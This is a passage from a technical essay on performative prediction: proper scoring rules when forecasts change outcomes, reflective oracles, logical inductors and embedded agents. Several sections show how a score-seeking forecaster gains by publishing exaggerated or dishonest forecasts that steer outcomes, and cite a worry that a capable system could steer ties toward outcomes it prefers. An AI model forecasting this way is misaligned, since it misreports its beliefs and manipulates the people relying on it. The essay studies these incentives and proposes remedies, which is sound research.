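Reflective oracles and logical inductors make self-fulfilling answers consistent, but neither construction rewards one consistent answer over another. For a forecaster that works for a score, however, some consistent forecasts earn better scores than others, and an inconsistent forecast can outscore them all. The standard theory of scoring excludes this possibility. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which John McCarthy explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

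Once that assumption fails, the best report depends on what the forecaster expects to follow from it. The forecaster can treat the report as a cause, by intervening on it, or as evidence, by conditioning on it. It can also do neither, by taking the probability of the event as given and reporting it.

### Inaccuracy and uncertainty

With the quadratic penalty, a forecast p costs (p − q)² + q(1 − q) on average, where q is the probability of the event. If the audience reacts to the forecast, q is f(p), and the expected penalty is

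L(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The squared gap measures the forecast's inaccuracy, and the other term measures the outcome's uncertainty. The forecaster can reduce that uncertainty by publishing a number that makes the outcome easier to predict.

In the three-depositor bank, all three fixed points have zero inaccuracy. The uncertainty is 0.25 at 1/2 and zero at 0 and 1, so a forecaster that minimises its expected penalty never publishes 1/2. But it is indifferent between 0 and 1, so the score doesn't determine whether the bank survives.

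Now suppose that investors follow forecasts about a start-up, and that it raises enough money with probability f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The only fixed point is 0.5, where the expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster publishes 1, the probability of success rises to 0.9 and the expected penalty falls to 0.10, of which 0.01 comes from inaccuracy and 0.09 from the remaining uncertainty. Publishing 0 gives the same penalty. The expected penalty L(p) simplifies to 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5, so the only forecast that stays correct after publication has the worst expected score. A forecaster that publishes 1 has made no mistake in its reasoning. It knows that the probability will be 0.9, and it accepts a little inaccuracy because publishing 1 greatly reduces the uncertainty.

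### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

In 2020, Hardt, Mendler-Dünner, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic introduced two terms that distinguish these forecasts. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected penalty when we judge every forecast by the outcomes it would produce. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would do better on the outcomes this one produces. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. For the start-up, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

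Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If a forecast of p makes the coin land heads with probability f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p, the stable forecast is 0.75. The optimal forecast is about 0.833, but publishing it makes the probability of heads about 0.767, so the forecast is nearly 7 percentage points too high. It lowers the expected penalty only from 0.188 to 0.183.

Setting the derivative of L to zero shows what determines the gap. At any optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1,

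p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, or how much the probability moves per unit of change in the forecast. For the coin, the slope is 0.2 and the forecast is 0.333 away from 1/2, which gives the gap of 0.067. When the audience follows the forecast, the forecaster exaggerates, and it exaggerates more the more influence it has and the more confident it already is. Such a forecast is honest only if it equals 1/2 or the slope there is zero.

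Both exceptions require a coincidence. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that if we draw the reaction function at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point with probability zero. The theorem doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, so it doesn't apply to the three-depositor bank.

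The paper's own bank example has the reaction function f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which gives the probability of a run when the forecaster publishes p. Its fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and none of them is optimal under the quadratic penalty. Publishing the honest forecast of 0.9 gives an expected penalty of 0.09, but publishing 1 makes the probability of a run 0.946 and gives an expected penalty of only 0.054.

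Because every forecast is within 1/2 of 1/2, the formula for the gap implies that an optimal forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most half the steepest slope, α. If moving the forecast by 10 percentage points never moves the probability by more than 2, the forecast is within 0.1 of the resulting probability. It can be further from the fixed point. When α is below 1, that distance is at most α/(2(1 − α)), which is 0.125 for α = 0.2 and 0.5 for α = 0.5.

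Oesterheld and colleagues checked these bounds on linear reaction functions with slopes from 0 to 1, and found that for every slope up to 0.5, some function attains them. Above 0.5, the largest possible inaccuracy starts to fall as the slope increases, because forecasts can't go above 1 and the outcome follows the forecast more closely. The start-up has a slope of 0.8 and the largest inaccuracy possible for that slope, which is only 0.1. Yet its best-scoring forecasts are 0.5 away from the fixed point, so a forecaster with a lot of influence can look nearly accurate while moving the outcome a long way.

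### Can a better scoring rule keep the forecaster honest?

The quadratic penalty is only one proper rule, and a different rule might leave less room for exaggeration. By a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has an expected score of the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p),

where q is the true probability, higher scores are better, and G is a convex curve. An honest forecaster expects the score G(q). Repeating the calculation with f(p) in place of q gives

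p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The slope G′ measures how quickly the expected score for an honest forecast rises with the probability forecast, and the curvature G″ measures how heavily the rule penalizes inaccuracy. To keep the gap small, the curvature must be large compared with the slope at every forecast. The exponential G(p) = e^(Kp) achieves this when K is large, because its slope divided by its curvature is 1/K everywhere. With K = 80, the best report about the start-up is 0.55, which produces a probability of 0.54, whereas the quadratic penalty led to reports of 0 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any yes-or-no question with a known limit on the slope of f, some rule of this kind brings the optimal report as close to the truth as the designer wants.

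One drawback of the exponential rule is that its stakes are extremely uneven. With K = 80, a small error near 2/3 is penalized about 600,000 times as heavily as an error of the same size near 1/2. Nobody could sensibly pay a human expert on such a scale, and an AI model trained with this rule might predict probabilities near 1/2 much less well. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with such a guarantee, the stakes differ by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted inaccuracy shrinks.

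The other drawback appears when there are several fixed points. An honest forecaster at a fixed point p earns G(p), and because G is convex, its maximum over the fixed points is at the highest or the lowest one. Under the exponential rule, it is always at the highest. In the three-depositor bank, the best report is then 1, and the bank fails. The mirror-image rule, with e^(−Kp), makes 0 the best report, and the bank survives. The quadratic penalty left the forecaster indifferent between these two reports, but with either exponential rule, a rule adopted to improve honesty also determines whether the bank fails.

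With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small, even if the designer knows the limit on the slope. When the audience's influence is weak, the smallest inaccuracy any rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to that influence. Suppose a rule gives especially high scores when candidate A is likely to win, and moving probability from candidate B to candidate C in the forecast makes A more likely to win. The forecaster can then gain by misreporting the balance between B and C, an opportunity it lacks when there are only two candidates.

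These impossibility results concern rules that must work for every reaction function within the limit. A designer who knows more about the audience can do better. Alan Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* studies particular reactions, such as drift and reversion, in a model that includes audits. It constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome.

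Repetition would also help, because the penalty could then measure inaccuracy without uncertainty. Suppose the forecaster publishes one number p for two similar start-ups that succeed or fail independently, and let x and y be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The penalty (p − x)(p − y) has the expected value (p − f(p))², which is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else. This method needs two similar events for each forecast, however, and an election or a run on a particular bank happens only once.

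To see how large the errors might be with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for questions with five possible outcomes. They found the report with the best quadratic score for 948 of them; the other calculations didn't finish in time. On average, the report was a straight-line distance of 0.100 from the distribution it produced and 0.152 from the fixed point. Moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another is a distance of about 0.1. The strength of the audience's reaction predicted the error only moderately, with a correlation of 0.31, and the location of the fixed point had a larger though less reliable effect. These figures show only that errors of this size don't require specially constructed examples, because random linear functions don't model any real audience.

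### Taking the outcome as given

All these forecasters search for the report whose consequences score best. A forecaster can instead treat the outcomes it has observed as fixed, fit its forecast to them, and repeat this when the outcomes change. Companies do something similar when they retrain a deployed predictive model on recent data. For a single probability and the quadratic penalty, each retraining replaces the forecast p with f(p).

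Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with the same co-authors, prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved and the audience reacts weakly enough. In the single-probability case, the condition is that the slope of f stays below some number less than 1. In the start-up example, which meets this condition, retraining from a forecast of 1 produces 0.9, 0.82, 0.756 and so on. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5.

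The expected penalty rises along the way:

| Round | Published forecast | Probability it produces | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.756 | 0.189 |
| 4 | 0.756 | 0.705 | 0.211 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 |

Each new forecast would have done better than the previous one on the outcomes that the previous one produced. But publishing the new forecast changes the outcomes and makes them less predictable.

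In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) object that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop algorithms that minimise the loss after the audience reacts. That objective is sensible for a company whose loss measures something it wants to reduce, but it is a poor one for someone who consults a forecaster to learn the truth, because it leads to a forecast of 0 or 1 for the start-up.

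The two solutions are close when the audience reacts weakly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the stable point as a good approximation of the optimal one under certain assumptions. The 2020 paper proves a bound on the distance between them, which is twice the slope for a single probability and the quadratic penalty. For the coin, the bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083. For the start-up, the bound is 1.6, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

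The three-depositor bank doesn't meet the condition for convergence because f has a slope of 1.5 at 1/2, so repeated retraining drives the forecast away from 1/2, for example from 0.4 to 0.352, then 0.284, and on towards 0. The slope is zero at 0 and at 1, so retraining settles quickly once the forecast is near either. If the outcome depends on a sharp threshold, retraining may never settle. For the modified program D, which returns 1 only when the forecast is below 1/2, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The optimal forecast is 1/2, with a penalty of 0.25, even though D is then certain to return 0.

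Oesterheld and colleagues show that other procedures also lead to fixed points, or close to them, if they hold the outcome's probability constant while choosing the forecast. One such procedure learns by making small adjustments based on recent outcomes. Another is a prediction market in which each trader has too little weight to gain much by moving the outcome. They regard such procedures as potentially safer for AI systems, since the forecasts are honest and nothing optimises the choice among fixed points. That choice still has consequences, though, and it depends on arbitrary factors such as the initial forecast.

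### When the reaction comes before the report

Intervening and conditioning agree when the report affects the outcome and carries no other information about it. They can disagree when someone predicts the forecaster. Suppose the start-up's investors run a copy of the forecaster's program the night before and invest according to the number it gives. The forecaster then files its report in an archive that nobody reads. The copy always gives the same number as the original, so the start-up still succeeds with probability f(p) when the forecaster reports p, but the report no longer affects the outcome.

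Suppose a forecaster expects to report 0.5. The copy also reported 0.5, so the probability of success is 0.5. If the forecaster treats reporting 1 as an intervention, do(forecast = 1), the probability stays at 0.5 because the investments have already happened. Reporting 1 would give an expected squared error of 0.5 instead of 0.25, so the forecaster still reports 0.5. A forecast is ratifiable if it has the lowest expected error given that the forecaster will make it. For a forecaster that intervenes in this setting, the ratifiable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

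By contrast, a forecaster that conditions on its report treats a report of 1 as strong evidence that the copy also reported 1 and that the investors put in their money, so success has probability 0.9 given that report. The expected penalty is 0.10, as it was with publication, and the forecaster reports 0 or 1. It still favours reports that go with predictable outcomes, even though its report doesn't cause the outcome.

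For the start-up, the three treatments compare as follows.

| How the forecaster treats its report | Investors read the report | Investors ran a copy beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening on it | Success has probability f(p); it reports 0 or 1 | The probability stays put; only 0.5 is ratifiable |
| Conditioning on it | Success has probability f(p); it reports 0 or 1 | Success has probability f(p); it reports 0 or 1 |
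| Holding the outcome fixed | The probability stays put; only 0.5 is ratifiable | The probability stays put; only 0.5 is ratifiable |

In the three-depositor bank, the reports with the lowest penalty are also 0 and 1. But whenever the probability does not change, all three fixed points are ratifiable, including 1/2.

Real cases may fall between the two columns. Suppose some investors react to the published report and the others to a copy, and let s be the share of the total reaction that comes from the published report. A forecaster that intervenes can influence only that share. If s is below 25 per cent, only 0.5 is ratifiable. If s is above 62.5 per cent, only 0 and 1 are. Between those values, all three are ratifiable, so a question with one fixed point can still have several ratifiable reports.

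The published-forecast column also assumes that nothing else connects the report with the outcome. That assumption fails for a forecaster that has inspected a bank's loans, because its report then reveals what it found. Heitzig notes that if an oracle models its own report as the effect of earlier causes, such as its parameters, the reaction function should use the intervention do(answer = p). This gives the effect of announcing p and leaves out what the announcement would reveal about the oracle. Using the intervention doesn't stop an oracle from choosing announcements for their effects. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent that with training in which the effects of deployed predictions never serve as a reward.

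### When the world reacts to a belief

A forecaster that publishes a probability of 1 about the start-up still believes 0.9. Philosophers have studied a harder case, in which the world reacts to the belief itself and the thinker can't believe one number while reporting another. Accuracy-first epistemology holds that accuracy is the fundamental good for beliefs and that rules of rational belief hold because following them promotes accuracy. In 2013, Hilary Greaves argued that this view recommends irrational beliefs when the truth depends on what one believes. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) sets out her cases and defends the view against them.

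In the case called Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. His chance of success equals p, his degree of belief that he will succeed. The reaction function is therefore f(p) = p, and every degree of belief is a fixed point. The expected penalty is p(1 − p), so if Bob chose his belief for its effect on his accuracy, he would choose 0 or 1.

In the Promotion case, Alice's chance of promotion is one minus her degree of belief that she will get it, because her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence. The case has the same form as the road that drivers avoid when they expect a jam. Its only fixed point is 1/2, which also has the lowest expected penalty, so here a belief chosen for its effects is the same as an honest one.

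Greaves's most troubling case is Imps. Emily can plainly see a child in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her degree of belief that the first child is there. If she believes her eyes and sets x = 1, each of the ten comes out with probability 1/2. Her best forecast for each is then 1/2, which gives a total expected penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead persuades herself that the first child is not there, all ten will certainly come out, and she can be certain that they will. Her only penalty is then 1, for her false belief about the first child. A thinker that chose beliefs for their total accuracy would therefore deny the child it could see.

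Michael Caie argued, also in 2013, that the pursuit of accuracy can even favour beliefs that violate the laws of probability. Let λ be the liar sentence "your degree of belief in λ is below 1/2". Your total penalty is the sum of the penalties for your beliefs in λ and in its negation. If you believe λ to degree 1/2, λ is false and the penalty for that belief is 0.25. You can then believe its negation to degree 1 with no further penalty, so the total is 0.25. These degrees of belief add up to 1.5, but the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. The lowest total penalty within those laws is 0.5, which you get by believing each sentence to degree 1/2.

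Konek and Levinstein reply that these arguments confuse evaluating the state of having a belief with evaluating the act of adopting it. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. An act is good if it makes the world fit a desire, but a belief is good if it fits the world, and making the world easier to fit does not make the belief better.

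On their account, a thinker should rank possible beliefs by how accurate it estimates them to be, holding the outcome fixed. Emily knows that the first child is there, so she should regard any state that denies it as less accurate than one that affirms it, whatever the summerhouse children do in response. Alice should be satisfied only with a degree of belief of 1/2. At 0.9, for example, she knows that her chance is 0.1 and must regard 0.1 as the more accurate belief, though adopting it would raise her chance to 0.9. Bob should be satisfied with any degree of belief, since his chance always matches it.

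The account needs a further principle for thinkers like the Emily who denies the child, whose own probabilities are wrong and so can't be used to estimate accuracy. Konek and Levinstein have her defer to the objective chances that she knows. They concede that this principle isn't fully general, because one could construct a case in which a thinker gains accuracy by holding false beliefs about the chances themselves. Deferring to those beliefs would then give the wrong answer.

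Their distinction is persuasive for beliefs, but it doesn't protect people who use a scored forecaster. Publishing a number is an act, and Konek and Levinstein agree that we should judge acts by their effects. If a forecaster wants only a low penalty, publishing 1 about the start-up is the right act by their standard. The mistake is rewarding a low penalty when the audience wants a report that matches the forecaster's belief.

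## How do agents built on these constructions treat their own outputs?

A forecaster can treat its report as a cause, as evidence or as neither, and an agent can treat its actions in the same three ways. Reflective oracles and logical inductors supply only probabilities, so a designer has to add a decision rule to choose an action. Different rules can lead to opposite actions even when they use the same oracle.

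### An agent whose action is an input

Fallenstein and colleagues describe the world as a program W that runs the agent's program A and returns the outcome. In their first example, the outcome is $20 if A outputs 0 and $15 if it outputs 1. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, W first draws a world at random according to the agent's beliefs.

The agent also needs a program W_A(a), which takes an action a as input and returns what would happen if the agent took it. Fallenstein and colleagues require W_A to give the same outcome as W when a is the action that A actually outputs.

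The agent compares its two actions using a machine E, which runs W_A(1) and W_A(0) to get their utilities and outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2. Suppose action 0 yields $20, with utility 1, and action 1 yields $15, with utility 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.375. Because this is below 1/2, a reflective oracle answers no to the query (E, 1/2), and the agent takes action 0 and gets $20.

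This design relies on the theorem that the agent A() = O(E, 1/2) takes an action with the highest expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2), meaning that it answers the query correctly. With three or more actions, the agent compares two of them, then compares the winner with the next, and so on.

"Expected utility" here means expected utility according to W_A, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine W_A. A game between copies shows how much depends on it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses, both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Let action 1 be cooperation, divide the payoffs by 3 to get utilities, and suppose that both players run A. There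 are two natural ways to write W_A(a):

- Replace only the agent's own output with a, and let the copy run A as usual. Whatever the copy does, defecting then gains the agent 1/3, so E outputs 1 with probability 1/3 and the agent defects.
- Replace both players' outputs with a. Cooperating then has utility 2/3 and defecting has 1/3, so E outputs 1 with probability 2/3 and the agent cooperates.

In each case the oracle's answer is certain, so the copies act alike. Either version of W_A therefore matches W for the action they actually take. Fallenstein and colleagues replace only the agent's own output, which makes their agent a causal decision theorist. An agent that replaced both outputs could use the same reflective oracle.

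### Ratifiability in Matching Pennies

Causal reasoning has difficulty when an action is evidence about the situation in which the agent takes it. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their agent with James Joyce and Allan Gibbard's proposal to choose only ratifiable actions in such cases. An action is ratifiable if it still has the best expected effects once the agent takes into account that it will choose that action. This condition is similar to the one for a ratifiable forecast.

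Suppose two players in Matching Pennies can predict each other accurately, and the first wins if their choices match. If the first player learns that it will play heads, it should conclude that its opponent has foreseen this and will play tails. It would then rather play tails, so heads is not ratifiable. Tails is not ratifiable for the same reason. Tossing a coin is ratifiable, because the opponent can foresee the toss but not its result.

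The oracle agent never updates on its own action, but it also chooses each option with equal probability, because its opponent uses the same oracle and the game has only one equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues call the oracle's constraints only "similar to self-ratification". That seems right, because reflectivity is a condition on the oracle all the players share, not a test that each agent applies to its own choice, as ratifiability is.

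In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, only defection is ratifiable. If an agent learns it is going to cooperate, it expects its copy to cooperate too, so switching to defection would raise its payoff from 2 to 3. If it learns it is going to defect, it expects its copy to defect too, so switching to cooperation would lower its payoff from 1 to 0.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* starts from an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that describes both the agent and its surroundings. The agent updates the weights of these hypotheses by Bayes's rule after every action and every observation.

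An agent with such a model can evaluate a possible action a in two ways. It can condition on a, updating its weights as though it had seen itself take the action, or it can intervene, leaving the weights unchanged until the next observation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts conditioning because it allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning rules out, and because it fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. The predictive model would work with either method.

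Suppose that an agent in the prisoner's dilemma gives probability α to the other player being an exact copy. Otherwise, the other player is an unrelated program that cooperates with probability c. If the agent expects itself to cooperate with the same probability under both hypotheses, its action tells it nothing about which is true. Conditioning then gives these expected payoffs:

- Cooperating: 2(α + (1 − α)c)
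- Defecting: 1 + 2(1 − α)c

The difference is 2α − 1, so the agent cooperates if α is above 1/2, whatever the value of c. If the agent intervenes instead, the other player's chance of cooperating is the same for both actions, so defecting is always better by 1.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also considers copies that do not know they are copies. They share a prior, play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Because they always act alike, each round gives them more evidence that they are copies. If α is the prior probability that the other agent is a copy, and m is the prior probability that an unrelated program would have made the same moves so far, the updated probability that the other agent is a copy is α/(α + (1 − α)m).

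Suppose α is 0.2 and a tenth of unrelated programs defect forever. Of the rest, half cooperate from round one, a quarter from round two, an eighth from round three, and so on. The copies defect for the first three rounds, and the probability each assigns to facing a copy rises from 0.20 to 0.31, 0.43 and then 0.54. Since this is now above 1/2, they cooperate in round four, which raises it to 0.82, and they keep cooperating. If α had started below 1/11, the probability would never have passed 1/2, and they would have defected forever.

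The prior therefore determines whether the copies ever cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues for a large α on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents. In this example, a large α also does little harm if it turns out to be wrong, because the first round in which the players act differently refutes the copy hypothesis.

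An agent that models only its surroundings can also learn to cooperate, but only by holding a false belief. If one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies its moves, it comes to think that its own cooperation causes the other player to cooperate.

### The reflective universal inductor

The copies learn to predict each other because their hypotheses include the simple policies they end up following, where a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after any history. In general, an agent's policy depends on its predictive model, but the model also has to include that policy among its hypotheses. One solution to this circularity is to let all the hypotheses use a reflective oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops this solution and adds an alternative, the reflective universal inductor.

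This inductor is a weighted average, ρ, of machines that may consult a special oracle. The oracle answers only questions about ρ, such as whether ρ gives a probability above p that the next bit after a certain history is 1. Like a reflective oracle, it may answer at random when the probability equals p. Despite the name, the construction has no traders and no prices. The paper proves that such an inductor exists for any prior that gives every machine positive weight and that a program can approximate from below. It also proves that the inductor's predictions converge to the correct probabilities in any universe that one of these machines generates.

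| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What queries are about | Any machine that uses the oracle | The weighted average ρ |
| Probability that a machine never produces its next output | The oracle divides it between 0 and 1 | ρ leaves it out |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Oracle calls | No limit | Each machine sets a limit before the calls for each bit |
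| Planning | Unlimited horizon | A limited number of steps |

Leaving out the missing probability removes one arbitrary influence on the forecasts. But the paper does not establish whether each prior has only one reflective universal inductor. If some priors have several, this construction also needs a rule for choosing among them.

### An agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, plans over an unlimited future using a weighted average of all environments that a program can approximate from below. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. For each action, it estimates its total reward from taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Unlike the embedded agents, Self-AIXI keeps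 its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment.

Catt and colleagues gave conditions under which Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI. One condition is that the agent's own policy must belong to the class of policies that its self-model covers. Wyeth and colleagues point out that Catt and colleagues did not construct any class that meets this condition. Simply adding the agent's policy to the class doesn't work, because that changes the self-model and so may change the policy.

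Wyeth and colleagues solve this by using the class of all policies that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute. The class contains a self-model that gives weight to every policy in it. It also contains a Self-AIXI policy based on that self-model, because the oracle can make all the comparisons the agent needs, though the agent may have to randomise when actions tie. The agent can therefore have consistent beliefs about its own policy. A second theorem extends this result to environments that use the same oracle.

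Convergence to AIXI needs a further condition, roughly that following the self-model does not become much worse after an action the agent wouldn't normally take. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown that this condition holds for any combination of policies and environments. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the condition fails for Solomonoff's weighted averages. That paper avoids needing it by using agents that plan further ahead as time passes.

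Self-AIXI also has to decide whether its current action is evidence about its later ones. Wyeth and colleagues found that one equation in the 2023 paper omits the update on the latest action, which would make the agent a kind of one-step causal reasoner. They think the omission was probably unintended.

An agent's choice can depend on whether it treats its action today as evidence about its action tomorrow. Suppose it gets 3 for each day it spends its money, 8 if it saves on both of two days, and nothing for saving on only one. Its self-model gives probability 1/4 to always saving and 3/4 to always spending. If the agent updates on today's action, it expects to repeat that action tomorrow, so saving today is worth 8 and spending is worth 6. If it doesn't update, it expects to spend tomorrow with probability 3/4 whatever it does today, so saving is worth 4.25 and spending is worth 5.25.

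### Equilibria that depend on untaken actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines two kinds of equilibrium for agents that condition on their own actions. In one, the subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own model, and each model predicts how the agents actually play. The paper proves that in repeated games, play comes arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if each agent's model gives some weight to the actual universe and never rules out any action.

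In an embedded equilibrium, the agents must also agree on what an unexpected action would imply. They share a distribution over possible universes that reflects known relations between the agents, such as being copies of each other. They use this distribution to infer what an action would imply even if it has probability 0 in actual play. Agents that all start with the same model approach this kind of equilibrium.

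Mutual cooperation between copies can be an equilibrium of both kinds, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because each copy would gain by defecting if the other's strategy stayed the same.

If the copies always cooperate, a perfectly accurate model gives defection probability 0, so conditioning on defection means dividing by 0. The paper therefore considers a sequence of models that give every action some probability and approach the actual play. In its example, each model gives probability 1 − ε to both players cooperating and ε to both defecting. However small ε is, defecting in these models implies that the other player defects too, so defecting is worth only 1.

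A different sequence could approach the same play while giving probability ε to the agent defecting alone. Defecting would then be worth 3, so cooperation would no longer be the best response. Nothing that happens while both players cooperate can show which sequence is right.

The paper proves that when agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, any set of deterministic policies, however bad, forms a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent that believes any change of policy would be disastrous never changes its policy, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

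### Outputs that a logical inductor expects never to happen

The logical induction criterion covers prices and includes no decision rule. One simple rule to add is to choose the output a with the highest conditional chance of success, which is

price of "the agent outputs a and succeeds" ÷ price of "the agent outputs a".

Suppose an agent uses this rule to choose a route to work each day. The old route gets it there on time 60 per cent of the time, as the agent correctly estimates. The new route would get it there on time 90 per cent of the time, but the agent has never tried it. The inductor assigns a probability of 0.01 to "the agent takes the new route" and 0.003 to "the agent takes the new route and arrives on time". The estimate for the new route is therefore 0.003/0.01 = 0.3, so the agent takes the old one.

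Dividing by a small price magnifies errors. If the second price were 0.009 instead of 0.003, the estimate would be 0.9 and the agent would switch. The same error of 0.006 in a price for the old route would change that route's estimate by less than 0.01. The criterion makes many pricing errors shrink towards 0 over time, but an error can still be large compared with a price that is also shrinking.

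Traders won't necessarily correct the estimate. A trader with an accurate estimate for the new route could buy one share of "takes the new route and arrives on time" and sell 0.9 of a share of "takes the new route". It receives 0.006 for this trade and keeps the money when the agent takes the old route, because both sentences are then false. But a trader that predicts the new route is always late, and sells "takes the new route and arrives on time", also keeps what it receives. While the agent avoids the new route, the traders' profits do not depend on how good that route is. Both prices fall towards 0, and their ratio need not approach 0.9.

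The estimate can therefore be self-confirming, because a low estimate leads the agent to avoid the new route, which leaves the estimate untested. An estimate that is too high would not last in the same way, because if it rose above 0.6, the agent would take the new route and traders could then profit from correcting it.

The agent would not need to divide prices if it had a program like W_A that takes the route as an input. The inductor could price sentences about what that program outputs for the new route, and the deductive process could settle them whichever route the agent took. But someone would have to supply the program, as Fallenstein and colleagues supply W_A to their agent.

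### What forced exploration repairs, and what it costs

Another remedy is to make the agent pick its route at random on some days, say 2 per cent. It then takes the new route on at least 1 per cent of all days, whatever its estimates. As long as efficient traders can't predict which days are random, the price of "the agent takes the new route" stays near 0.01 instead of falling towards 0. The agent's trips keep testing bets on the new route, so the estimate moves towards 0.9 and the agent switches.

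This can be slow, since 20 trials of the new route would take about 2,000 days. After the switch, the agent still takes the old route on 1 per cent of days, which makes it late about one extra time a year. Exploration is much more harmful if an option does permanent damage. An agent that tries such an option on 1 per cent of days has a 97 per cent chance of trying it within a year. Exploring less often over time reduces the daily harm but delays learning. If the agent explores with probability 1/n on day n, it will always explore again eventually, but it can expect only about ten exploratory days in the first 10,000.

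Exploration can also change what the agent learns. Suppose two copies of an agent normally defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but each cooperates at random on 1 per cent of days. If their random choices are independent, a copy that cooperates almost always faces a defector. The copies learn that cooperating is worth 0.02 and defecting 1.02, so they continue to defect. An agent that intervened would get the same numbers, because the random choice breaks the link between one copy's action and the other's. If the copies used the same random choices, their actions would always match, so they would learn that cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, and start cooperating.

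Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which is more selective. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.1 to the new route being on time 90 per cent of the time, and 0.9 to its being on time 30 per cent of the time. Its average estimate is 0.36, so an agent that cared only about today would stay on the old route. With Thompson sampling, it has a one in ten chance of trying the new route for a while. If it then arrives on time on nine days out of ten, the probability of the favourable hypothesis rises above 0.99. If the new route is bad, the agent tries it less often as the evidence against it grows.

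Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who use a reflective oracle and Thompson sampling eventually play nearly best responses to one another, with probability approaching 1. This holds even if they don't initially know the game, or that there are other players. Agents that simply maximise expected reward under their beliefs have no such general guarantee. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves it to future work to adapt Thompson sampling to agents that condition on their own actions. The example of the copies suggests one difficulty, since whether they learn to cooperate depends on whether they explore at the same time.

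## Can a rule fixed in advance choose among the consistent forecasts?

So far, accidents have decided which consistent answer a predictor gives, such as the numbering of programs, the first forecast someone happened to try, or the weights in a prior. A designer could instead write down a rule before anyone asks the question. Heitzig's founder, whose investors also read the oracle's answer, makes a good test case for such rules. When the oracle announces a probability p, her start-up succeeds with probability

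g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

| Announced probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resulting probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

An announcement of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 comes true. If the oracle declines to answer, the start-up succeeds with probability 0.4.

Scoring the consistent forecasts can leave a tie. At a fixed point, the expected quadratic penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8 but 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9. An oracle that minimises this penalty and may give only consistent answers therefore scores equally well whether it forecasts that a start-up will probably fail or that it will probably succeed. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to break such ties in favour of outcomes it prefers.

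### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

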